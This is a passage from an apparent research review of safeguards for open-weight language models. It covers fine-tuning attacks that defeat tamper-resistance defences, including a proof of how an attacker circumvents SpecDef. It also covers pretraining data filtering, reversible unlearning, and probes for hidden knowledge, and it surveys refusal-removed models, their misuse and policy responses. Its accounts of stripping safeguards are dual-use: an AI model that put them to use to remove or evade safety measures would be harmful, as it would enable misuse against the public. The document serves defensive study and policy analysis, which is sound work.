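Developers may also adapt a defence to their own tests without meaning to. Tamirisa and colleagues chose many of their test attacks early in the project and added others that had broken earlier versions of TAR. This is a sensible way to improve a defence, but it means they developed the finished version knowing some of the tests it would face. Outsiders use attacks that the defence was not adjusted to survive.

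Qi and colleagues recommend that developers make more limited claims, like those made for safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. A developer could similarly state which attacks a model withstood, for how many steps and at what settings. Qi and colleagues tested only the kinds of attack that the developers claimed to resist, so their results can't be dismissed as outside the defences' intended scope.

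The number of steps is also a poor guide to what an attack costs. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a fairly small model cost about $200, or two cents a step. At that price, the longest of the four successful attacks on TAR would cost about $2.50. Steps cost more on larger models, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps grows with model size, so it is unclear whether a defence that is cheap to break on a small model would be more of an obstacle on a very large one.

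Most developers of leading open-weight models have not published tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues knew of only one exception when they wrote, gpt-oss. Without such tests, people who download a model have no good evidence of how long its safeguards would last.

### A limit on slowing attackers down

Better testing exposes weak defences, but it can't show whether a strong one is possible. Rosati and colleagues approach that question mathematically, for defences that work by making harmful fine-tuning slower. In an idealised case, the number of steps k that the best method of its type needs to bring the error within ε of its minimum is about

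k ≈ √(2Ld²/ε)

where d is the distance from the current weights to the attacker's goal and L measures how sharply the error curves as the weights change. A defender can't do much about d, because a trained model is already close to the weights that many new tasks require. The remaining option is to increase L. Sharper curvature forces the attacker to take smaller steps, because larger ones overshoot.

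Their own defence, SpecDef, does this without changing the model's answers. A toy model with a single weight of 2 turns an input x into 2x. SpecDef would replace that weight with two weights, 20,000 and 0.0001, whose product is still 2. If training adds 0.001 to the original weight, the output changes only to 2.001x, but if it adds 0.001 to the smaller new weight, the output becomes 22x. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore wrecks the model almost at once unless its steps are extremely small.

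SpecDef applies the same idea to selected layers and takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b. When Rosati and colleagues multiplied the chosen values by 10,000, this model broke down after about 10 steps of fine-tuning at each of three learning rates. On Llama 3.1 8B, SpecDef hardly affected scores on general tests. These results again come from the developers' own tests, but this time they also proved how an attacker could defeat the defense.

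Let M be the largest stretching factor in any of the model's n layers, meaning the most that a layer can magnify its input. An attacker who knows about the defence can spread this stretching over extra layers. The theorem states that, to reduce the largest factor from M to

M^(1/k)

the attacker needs to add at most (k − 1)n simple layers. Here k is a whole number that the attacker chooses, not the number of steps. With M = 10,000 and k = 4, the largest factor falls to 10. If the defender squares M to 100 million, the attacker only has to double k to 8 to reach 10 again. The defender can make M enormous, but the attacker's costs grow only with its logarithm.

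Rosati and colleagues conclude that any defence of this type gives limited security against a skilled attacker, and that lasting protection must do more than slow fine-tuning. Their proof makes technical assumptions about the network, which they say common designs meet with mild additions. The proof doesn't clearly cover the conflict between gradients in SEAM, which tries to make the attack destructive as well as slow. It also doesn't rule out defences that remove or omit the dangerous knowledge, although Casper and colleagues suspect that training a finished model may never remove some kinds of knowledge deeply.

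### Protection against accidents

Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose, such as customer service, can unintentionally make it refuse fewer harmful requests. TamperBench found this effect even when the training data was harmless. Rosati and colleagues treat such accidents as a separate problem from deliberate attacks, because a careless user doesn't search for a way around the defence.

The evidence for training is better against a weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues tested one with at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. After they tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, it lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama 3 8B only from 0.56 to 0.41.

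Wang and colleagues also tested SEAM by mixing harmful examples into ordinary training data. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the undefended model had a harmfulness score of 76.6%, while the SEAM model scored 9.5% and kept its general ability. SEAM could help protect a company that adapts an open-weight model for its customers, although someone who wanted a harmful model could still remove the protection.

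## Whether leaving out dangerous knowledge works better

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is a better safeguard than training the model to refuse, because an attacker has to teach it the missing material instead of just suppressing a refusal. In the tests so far, the computing needed to teach that material would still cost less than $100, so the protection depends mainly on how hard the material is to obtain. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, is easier to reverse because it usually hides the knowledge without removing it.

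### Filtering the training data

The main evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. To avoid working with truly dangerous material, they used the biology part of the WMDP benchmark.

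The filter has two stages. First, a program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which Llama 3.3 70B compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92% of documents contain few enough of these terms to pass without further checks. A small language model, trained on labelled examples, then classifies the remaining documents so that harmless ones that mention pathogens are kept and dangerous ones are removed. Because this second stage processes so little of the text, it used only about 0.83% as much computing as training the main model.

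The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training. A milder version used both stages for the final part of training, where it removed 5.0% of documents, compared with 9.4% in the strictest version.

Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate what a model knows, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension matched those of the unfiltered model.

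The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens about the missing subject, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which an ordinary user might do for harmless reasons, didn't improve the filtered models' scores on the missing subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text.

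Adding false documents about biology to the training data failed to strengthen the filter. These documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false text about biology helped the models guess the answers.

### The price of putting knowledge back

The long attack was cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing if the attacker already has suitable data. *Deep Ignorance* accepts that someone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more. It predicts that the data will be the main obstacle, since creating WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000. Truly dangerous material should be harder to collect, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

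Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict protein sequences, leaving all viral proteins out of the training data, and then fine-tuned the models on what they had left out. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, caught up with an unfiltered model after 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. Most of the missing sequences are in public databases, so anyone can still get them after they are filtered out of the training data.

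Recovery took three to six times as much computing for this model as for one with 650 million parameters. Much of the difference is because the larger model needs about four times as much computing per token. Maiwald and colleagues think the computing required could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but they trained only one model of each kind.

Filtering has a larger effect on bigger models before anyone attacks them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which let them keep more of the biology. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the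 equivalent was about 1/30 of the compute. Roland and colleagues also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, up to 5 billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford built their filter with a free interpretability tool, a Gemma Scope dictionary. They picked out 600 entries related to medicine and used them to label examples for a smaller, cheaper classifier. Published dictionaries can therefore help developers create safeguards as well as help auditors test them.

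In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the pretraining text and also trained models to be bad at medicine. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on the filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical articles each model then had to train on to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

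| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Suppression made recovery about 20 times as long in the largest model, with little loss on general text. But 20 times a small number can still be small. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the computation for the last entry in the table is

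6 × 1.03 billion × 2.09 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations

At the speed that Maiwald and colleagues assume, an H100 would finish this in about 40 seconds.

The filtered model in this test lost its protection after about 100,000 tokens of training, roughly 1/3,000 of the number used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. But this test measured how well the model predicted medical articles, while *Deep Ignorance* measured how well it answered questions. A model may get better at predicting articles by learning their style and vocabulary, long before it can answer difficult questions about their content. At the end of a longer attack, the model with suppression still did worse on medical questions than the one with filtering alone. An attacker would want correct answers, so the token counts in the table probably understate the protection. However, the developers ran these tests themselves, and earlier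 defences such as TAR did worse when outsiders attacked them.

### Dangerous text in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information included in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that another model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the right abstract. A search tool could supply such text automatically.

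One reply is that anyone who can find the text can also read it, so the model adds little. This argument is more convincing for a short abstract that contains the answer than for a large collection of technical papers, which a capable model could compare and explain. Developers can also combine safeguards. Models with circuit breaking answered poorly even with the abstract in the prompt, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences for open-weight models but, because of this weakness, advises developers not to rely on it alone.

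The same weakness can be an advantage for a closed service, because the provider could run a filtered model for everyone and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing material. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control what users add.

### The filter in gpt-oss

The best-documented attempt to leave dangerous knowledge out of a leading open-weight model is also the one most often cited as evidence against the approach. OpenAI's *gpt oss* describes how the company removed harmful text, especially about hazardous biology, from the model's pretraining data with filters it had built for GPT-4o. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) add in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut.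 After both models were trained further to stop them refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

Casper and colleagues cite this as a case in which filtering was ineffective. But the comparison is weak evidence against strict filtering, because the remaining half of the data may teach most of the same facts, and the two models also differed in other ways. Wallace and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that if halving the biology data made so little difference, an attacker might also gain little by training gpt-oss on more of it.

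Anthropic's experiments also show that the details matter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model's score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

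Filtering didn't significantly reduce the model's ordinary abilities. But the classifier that did best on artificial test documents didn't help on real training data. When the researchers added it as a second check, the model's score on the harmful questions rose slightly. They didn't test whether the filtered model withstood fine-tuning.

No developer of a leading open-weight language model appears to have published both a strict filter for its training data and the results of a fine-tuning attack on the filtered model. *Deep Ignorance* found that companies that mentioned such filtering in 2025 didn't say precisely what they had removed, how much, or how well it had worked. The developers of the protein model ESM3-open and the genome model Evo 2 left large groups of viruses out of the training data, but the results for protein models suggest that such filters are cheap to reverse.

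### Attitudes, narrow topics and computer security

Filtering is less useful against attitudes than against scientific knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* tested fine-tuning attacks on models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. These models didn't consistently resist the attacks better than unfiltered ones. The paper hypothesizes that this is because precise facts come from a small set of documents, while rudeness or willingness to help with a crime needs no precise facts. A model can learn to insult someone from almost any text about people, so removing toxic text may not prevent it.

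Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering out a narrow scientific topic doesn't give durable protection either. A model may be able to work out much of a niche topic from the surrounding field. It can also learn a surprising amount from the little material that filtering misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases in a few of its English training documents.

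Leaving computer security out of the training data would also deny that knowledge to defenders. Roland and colleagues tested a partial solution, which adds a small, removable block of weights for each sensitive field. Text from that field always trains its block but only sometimes trains the shared weights, so much of the specialised knowledge ends up in the block. Deleting the block leaves the model about as ignorant of the field as filtering that text out of the training data would.

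They tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and separate blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a block withstood fine-tuning on about half a million tokens nearly as well as filtering did, although they expect that much more data would restore some of the knowledge. The cybersecurity block learned from academic papers, and the method isolates the field as a whole without separating attack from defence, so a model without that block would also be worse at protecting software.

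### Why unlearning is easier to reverse

Filtering requires a developer to plan ahead, and to train a new model if the filter turns out to be poor. Unlearning would avoid this expense by changing the finished model. One common method makes the model worse at predicting text about the unwanted subject. Another, RMU, pushes the model's activations on such text towards a random pattern. Both also train the model to keep its other abilities.

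The effects of unlearning usually don't last. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that the unlearning method RMU had suppressed. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model biology, so the knowledge must have remained in the model. Unlearning methods were also among the defences that failed when Rosati and colleagues varied the learning rate. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports the same weakness in its own method and earlier ones. A provider that controls the weights can easily repeat the unlearning after every round of fine-tuning, but it can't do this for copies that others have downloaded.

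One explanation is that training makes whichever changes most easily produce a low score. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) measured how much individual neurons contributed to an answer before and after unlearning. The neurons that supported the answer stayed largely intact, while others began to suppress it. An attacker then only has to weaken that suppression.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, show mathematically how a model can keep information without revealing it. In its last step, a language model turns an activation R into a score for every possible next word:

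scores = WR + b

It then converts the scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. If there are two possible words, scores of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 88% and 12%. Scores of 8 and 6 give the same probabilities. If moving R along some direction v raises all the scores equally, a fact stored along v has no effect on the next word.

The researchers also consider directions that affect the scores slightly unevenly. Let S be the secret fact, Z the next word and C the text so far. Under certain assumptions about the noise in the activations, they prove that

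I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

Here, I is the information that the next word gives about the secret. ε measures how unevenly moving along v changes the scores, and μ is the average position along v for each possible value of the secret. Unlearning can reduce ε to zero, so that the answers reveal nothing about the secret. The amount of information in R has a separate lower limit that doesn't depend on ε, so R can still contain the secret.

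The theorem shows that this can happen, and experiments suggest that it does. The researchers trained a small decoder to read answers from each layer of models that had undergone unlearning, then tested it on questions it had not trained on. For example, when asked the year of a stag party in a news story they were meant to have forgotten, three of the models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the decoder recovered the correct year, 2005, from a late layer of each. The researchers' own unlearning method, which trains the model against such decoders, left much less to recover.

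Unlearning may still be useful as an additional safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models with circuit breaking withstood some attacks on prompts and activations better than models with either safeguard alone.

### Checking that knowledge is absent

If a developer says its model never learned a subject, outsiders can't confirm this by asking the model questions, because a model with hidden knowledge may give the same wrong answers. Access to the model's internals should help, but both positive and negative results from a probe can mislead.

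Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) show in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that a probe can give a misleading positive on models that classify pictures. They trained a model from scratch without any pictures from one of ten categories. As expected, the model never named that category, but a probe trained on its activations recognised pictures from the missing category 77% of the time. In a test with 100 categories, the probe scored 85% on a model trained without the category and 75% on one trained with it.

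The probe had learned the category from its own labelled examples, using general features the model picked up from other pictures. Rathi and Radford saw something similar in language models. Probes distinguished medical text from other text nearly as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease in filtered models. An auditor who finds a direction for "biology" in a filtered model has therefore learned very little about what the model still knows. A probe for finer distinctions is more informative, and a comparison with a model that lacks the knowledge is better still. In the picture test with ten categories, one unlearning method left a probe score of 92%, 15 points above the score for the model that had never seen the category. That gap is better evidence of leftover knowledge than the 92% alone.

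A negative result can also mislead. Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered information from models after RMU, although simple probes had suggested it was gone. A simple probe checks for information along one direction, and the knowledge may be present in a form that needs a more complex decoder. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from image models. It treats simple probes as a useful check, but one that can't show whether a model matches one retrained without the data.

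*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses dictionary entries that are active when a model recognises a name, and others that are active when the name is unfamiliar. After some common kinds of unlearning, the "known" entries became less active, but the "unknown" entries didn't become more active. The models had stopped talking about the person but didn't treat the name as unfamiliar. An auditor could look for the same mismatch in a model whose developer claims to have filtered its data. But recognising a name is much simpler than knowing how to do something dangerous, and a dictionary may miss knowledge in the parts of an activation it fails to capture.

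Fine-tuning on unrelated text may be a better test. If a model's score on the missing subject jumps after training on Wikipedia articles about other things, the model must already have had the knowledge, since the articles can't have supplied it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* passed this test, and those with only circuit breaking failed. A failure is strong evidence that the developer's claim is false, but a pass doesn't prove the claim true, because other training might still bring the knowledge out.

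To learn how a probe or dictionary behaves when knowledge is absent, researchers need models that they can be confident lack it. The *Deep Ignorance* team released its filtered and unfiltered models partly for this purpose, and what that absence looks like inside a model is still an open question. For other models, an auditor would learn most from the training data, which most developers keep private. Even a complete search of that data would leave some doubt because, as Casper and colleagues point out, nobody can yet predict which abilities a model will develop from text that a filter classifies as harmless.

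## How much harm modified models add and who can limit it

Thousands of models modified to remove their refusals are free to download, and criminals use some of them, but nobody has measured how much harm removing refusals adds. In computer security it probably adds little now, because leading open-weight models already comply with most requests. Developers, hosting sites and governments can make modified models harder to find and less convenient to run, but they can't stop someone who already has the weights.

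### Separating removal from release

The marginal risk of an altered model depends on how many people would use it to attempt something harmful and how often they would succeed, compared with what would happen without it. If N people make an attempt and each succeeds with probability p, the number of extra successes is

N₁p₁ − N₀p₀

where 1 stands for the situation with the altered model and 0 for the situation without it. Suppose 1,000 people would try with search engines and existing models, and 1% of them would succeed. If an altered model attracts 200 more people and raises the success rate to 1.5%, the number of successes rises from 10 to 18.

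The developer's release of the model, rather than the removal of its refusals, may have caused nearly all of the eight extra successes. If most of these people could have talked the unaltered model into helping, there would have been almost 18 successes even if nobody had removed its refusals.

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, seems to be such a case. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a copy without its safeguards complied with every harmful request. If the two sets of requests were comparable, removing the safeguards raised compliance by at most 36 percentage points over the simple techniques, and not at all where those techniques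 always worked. Fasano and colleagues published their results through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI similarly found that the safeguards of two earlier Chinese models barely impeded its tests.

Refusals are more of an obstacle in some other fields. For *Guardrails Under Test*, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, including two whose safeguards had been removed. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about operational security and planning. The two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of all requests.

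Even there, a user could get more compliance by lying about their purpose. When the testers changed the stated purpose from harm to research and left the technical content alone, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. The testers tried each request only once, so a persistent user would probably have done better.

A model that complies with a harmful request adds nothing if its answer is wrong or easy to find elsewhere. The testers therefore had an automated agent run equivalent web searches, and graded what each model's answer added to the results. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, 15 of the 27 models gave information beyond public sources at least once. At least 13 of those 15 still had their safeguards. This is evidence that a search engine isn't always as good as a model, but it doesn't show how much more the altered models added than their originals.

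### How far open models trail

Removing refusals gives a model no new abilities, so the danger also depends on how capable open-weight models are. In July 2026 AISI estimated that they trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in computer security, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. It measured the gap by matching each open model with an earlier closed model that did about equally well. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer attacks on simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matches the model with Opus 4.6 in computer security, and with OpenAI's six-month-old GPT-5.2 overall.

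Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and the two models performed similarly at building working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Chance could easily explain the difference. On general ability, the top eight models on one well-known leaderboard were all closed in October, and open models trailed by a few months, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

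Defenders can use the months before a comparable open model appears to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. An altered copy of the open model can't exploit flaws that have already been fixed, but a shorter gap leaves defenders less time to fix them.

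Price matters too, because an attacker may need many attempts. A long attack on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

No open model in these tests could complete a long attack reliably by itself. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11 of 32. A later joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a 32-step attack. The model reached step 17 on average, while the best American systems reached 28.5. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so real attacks should be harder.

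Observers disagree about how much this limits the harm. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have to lure victims to the site, and Lambert concludes that finding an exploit is only one of many steps. Saxe argues that no single task holds most criminal groups back, and that a private AI agent could help them with many tasks at once. The test results are compatible with both views, since open models can assist at many stages but a person still has to get them past the points where they stall.

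### Altered models in circulation

Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker. NPR reported that NCITE, an American research centre on terrorism, had counted over 6,000 abliterated models there earlier in the year, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliterated models outnumbered those altered by other methods. Fine-tuning could already remove refusals, so the growth suggests that the direction-based method mainly made removal more convenient.

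These counts don't show how many distinct or effective models there are. Uploaders choose the labels, so a labelled model may still refuse some requests and an altered model may have no label. One uploader claims that an altered version of GLM-5.3 still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

Downloads are somewhat better evidence of demand. In a joint investigation in May 2026, the Financial Times and the AI safety company Alice looked at one free tool for removing safeguards. According to the law firm Akerman, the tool's creator counted over 3,500 altered models made with it, with 13 million downloads in total. That averages about 3,700 downloads per model, but one person may download a model many times, and many people who download a model never use it for anything harmful.

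Very large models are harder to run privately. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. *Guardrails Under Test* calls this a logistical barrier, not a safety property, because somebody with enough hardware can run an altered copy and sell access to it. By September 2026 an American startup was selling access to an altered copy of GLM-5.3, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (2026). The startup markets the service for attack simulation and other security testing, and blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm.

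Such a service lets people without expensive chips use a powerful altered model, but it also again puts a company in a position to monitor customers and close accounts. Governments can regulate that company much more easily than thousands of private copies.

### What people have done with them

Criminals use models that don't refuse harmful requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) analyzes 212 cases of criminal AI services and traces them to eight underlying language models. The services wrote phishing emails, built fake websites and produced code for attacks, and some relied on uncensored models. This confirms misuse but doesn't show how much harm the models added, since criminals wrote phishing emails long before they had language models.

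The most serious documented harm involves image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. This evidence is a poor guide to the harm from language models, because the images are harmful in themselves, while a language model's answers usually do harm only if someone acts on them.

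In terrorism cases, people can easily confuse misuse of AI in general with misuse of altered models. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI was of practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools, but the total doesn't show that any of them had its refusals removed. Unaltered models often complied in the organisation's own trial, so many plotters may not have needed an altered one.

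Blanco found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026, more than a month after its weights were released. Lambert had taken the lack of such attacks as a sign that even a leak of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have increased cyberattacks without causing a disaster. Later in October, security teams disclosed a wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. Lambert largely stood by his view but wrote that he was nervous about it, and that "fine" might not be the right word for what was coming.

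A month without a known attack is weak evidence of safety. Victims may not notice an intrusion for some time, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with a provider. *Guardrails Under Test* makes the same point about terrorism, where prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier. The vulnerability disclosures are also weak evidence of danger, because defenders use AI to find and disclose flaws too.

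### What developers can do before release

A developer has the most control before it publishes the weights. It can try to remove the safeguards, measure what the altered model can do, and hold back the release if that model is too dangerous. For a long time, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test. Thinking Machines has since reported one for Inkling.

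Both companies asked how dangerous a fully compliant version would be. *Guardrails Under Test* calls for testing how well the safeguards resist removal, and argues that a competent team could do this for a leading model in a few weeks. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, nobody outside the company knew how well the model's safeguards would withstand a determined attack. Testing a fully compliant version is more useful for deciding whether to release a model, because no known safeguard lasts. Testing resistance to removal would mainly show customers and governments how long a safeguard can delay an attacker.

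Neither test is binding, so a developer can publish a model that fails. Withholding a model achieves little if a competitor releases a similar one a month later. Özcan and colleagues point out that without common standards, one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

Releasing a model in stages gives a developer time to learn from early users while it can still change its release plans. Z.ai tried this with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, it announced that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and it gave selected security partners early access, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Z.ai also added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen.

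Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in common use (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). A private copy runs without screening or monitoring, so the model's trained refusals were the only safeguard left. The American startup launched its altered version on 31 August, three days after the weights came out if Z.ai kept to its timetable.

The partners may still have found and fixed flaws during those two weeks, and nobody can undo those fixes by altering the model. A longer first stage would let them find and fix more. But small security teams and developers of open-source software would have to wait longer, and Z.ai argues that they should have advanced defence tools too, not just a few companies with closed models.

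Developers can also set terms of use, as the Qwen Team does for interpretability tools as well as models. The model cards for *Qwen-Scope* forbid people to use such tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". They also forbid producing harmful information that violates "public order, good morals, and socialist core values". Anyone who breaks these terms loses permission to use the dictionaries, and the project's owner has the final say on what the terms mean.

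These terms are unlikely to stop someone who wants a model without refusals, because that person can find the refusal direction without a dictionary and the Qwen Team can't see what happens on a private computer. An auditor who publishes results under a real name is at greater risk. If a journalist used the dictionaries to suppress political censorship in a Qwen model and published the uncensored answers, the company whose model was examined would decide whether the work counted as interference outside scientific research and whether the answers violated socialist core values.

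### What hosts can enforce

Hosting sites can't prevent anyone from altering a model, but they influence how many people can easily get an altered one. Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that distributing such models freely creates obvious risks, even though determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. In the formula, a host mostly affects N₁, the number of people who try.

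Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals doesn't necessarily break this rule, because its maker may have had another purpose. In early October 2026 the site removed an altered GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader's other altered models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3. A different uploader's version, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", also stayed up. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed only one.

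Enforcement has been slow in clearer cases too. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that thousands of models for generating images of real people, many apparently meant for making sexual ones, were still online more than a week after another news site had reported them.

Uploaders can easily evade a rule about how they describe their models by renaming the file. Testing what each model does would be harder to evade, though a copy that has lost its refusals on only one narrow subject could still pass. A host would also have to decide what share of harmful requests a model can answer before it is banned. If the host banned every model that answers most of them, it might have to remove some developers' unaltered releases.

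Provenance, the record of which model another was made from, could make such decisions easier. A host that knows a copy's parent can send both the same requests and check whether the copy refuses far fewer. It could also warn everyone who has built on a model when auditors find a fault in it. Casper and colleagues list better methods for tracing models as an open technical problem, because models often pass through many people and several countries. But uploaders can leave out a model's parent, and if one host rejects their model, they can move to another with looser rules.

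Hosts can also require users to accept conditions or apply for access before they download a model. One of the altered GLM-5.3 versions on Hugging Face already has such conditions. These requirements discourage casual users and create a record of who downloaded the model, but they work only until someone who has downloaded it posts a copy elsewhere.

### What governments can require

An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed American agencies to set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, and a classified process for testing the models' cybersecurity capabilities (*Guardrails Under Test*). The review covers the main AI developers but not open-weight models, according to 商傳媒, and no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. Review before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

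Congress has paid more attention to open-weight models. In April 2026, NCITE showed altered models to House members (WYSU, 2026). On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the security news site The Record, the chairs called the trend a security risk, recommended barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and urged more investment in American open models.

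Procurement rules of this kind could protect the government from a hidden fault in a model it depends on. They would do little about refusal removal, because a person who wants an altered model for a crime can get one without a federal contract. American models would be no safer from refusal removal, since researchers have removed safeguards from Llama and Gemma models as easily as from Qwen models.

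A ban on releasing open-weight models would go much further. According to Lawfare, a source close to the Trump administration claims that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for one every three to five months. Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban. An American ban wouldn't remove existing copies or bind developers in China, which produces the strongest open-weight models. It would also end independent inspection of the models it covered.

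The European Union's AI Act applies to open as well as closed models. A voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, helps developers comply with it. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code recommends putting core safety measures in place before release, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Because developers can't easily monitor an open-weight model after release, the code also calls for careful documentation and warnings to the people who build on it. This could give auditors better information, but it doesn't prevent a third party from removing the model's refusals later.

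*Guardrails Under Test* suggests that companies that run models for paying customers should also have duties. A government could require them to check what an altered model will do, keep records and cut off customers who abuse it. This seems the most practical way to limit access to the largest altered models, because few people can run them without such a company. The rule wouldn't cover smaller models run on private computers, and a company could move to a country that doesn't enforce it.

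### Limiting removal without limiting audits

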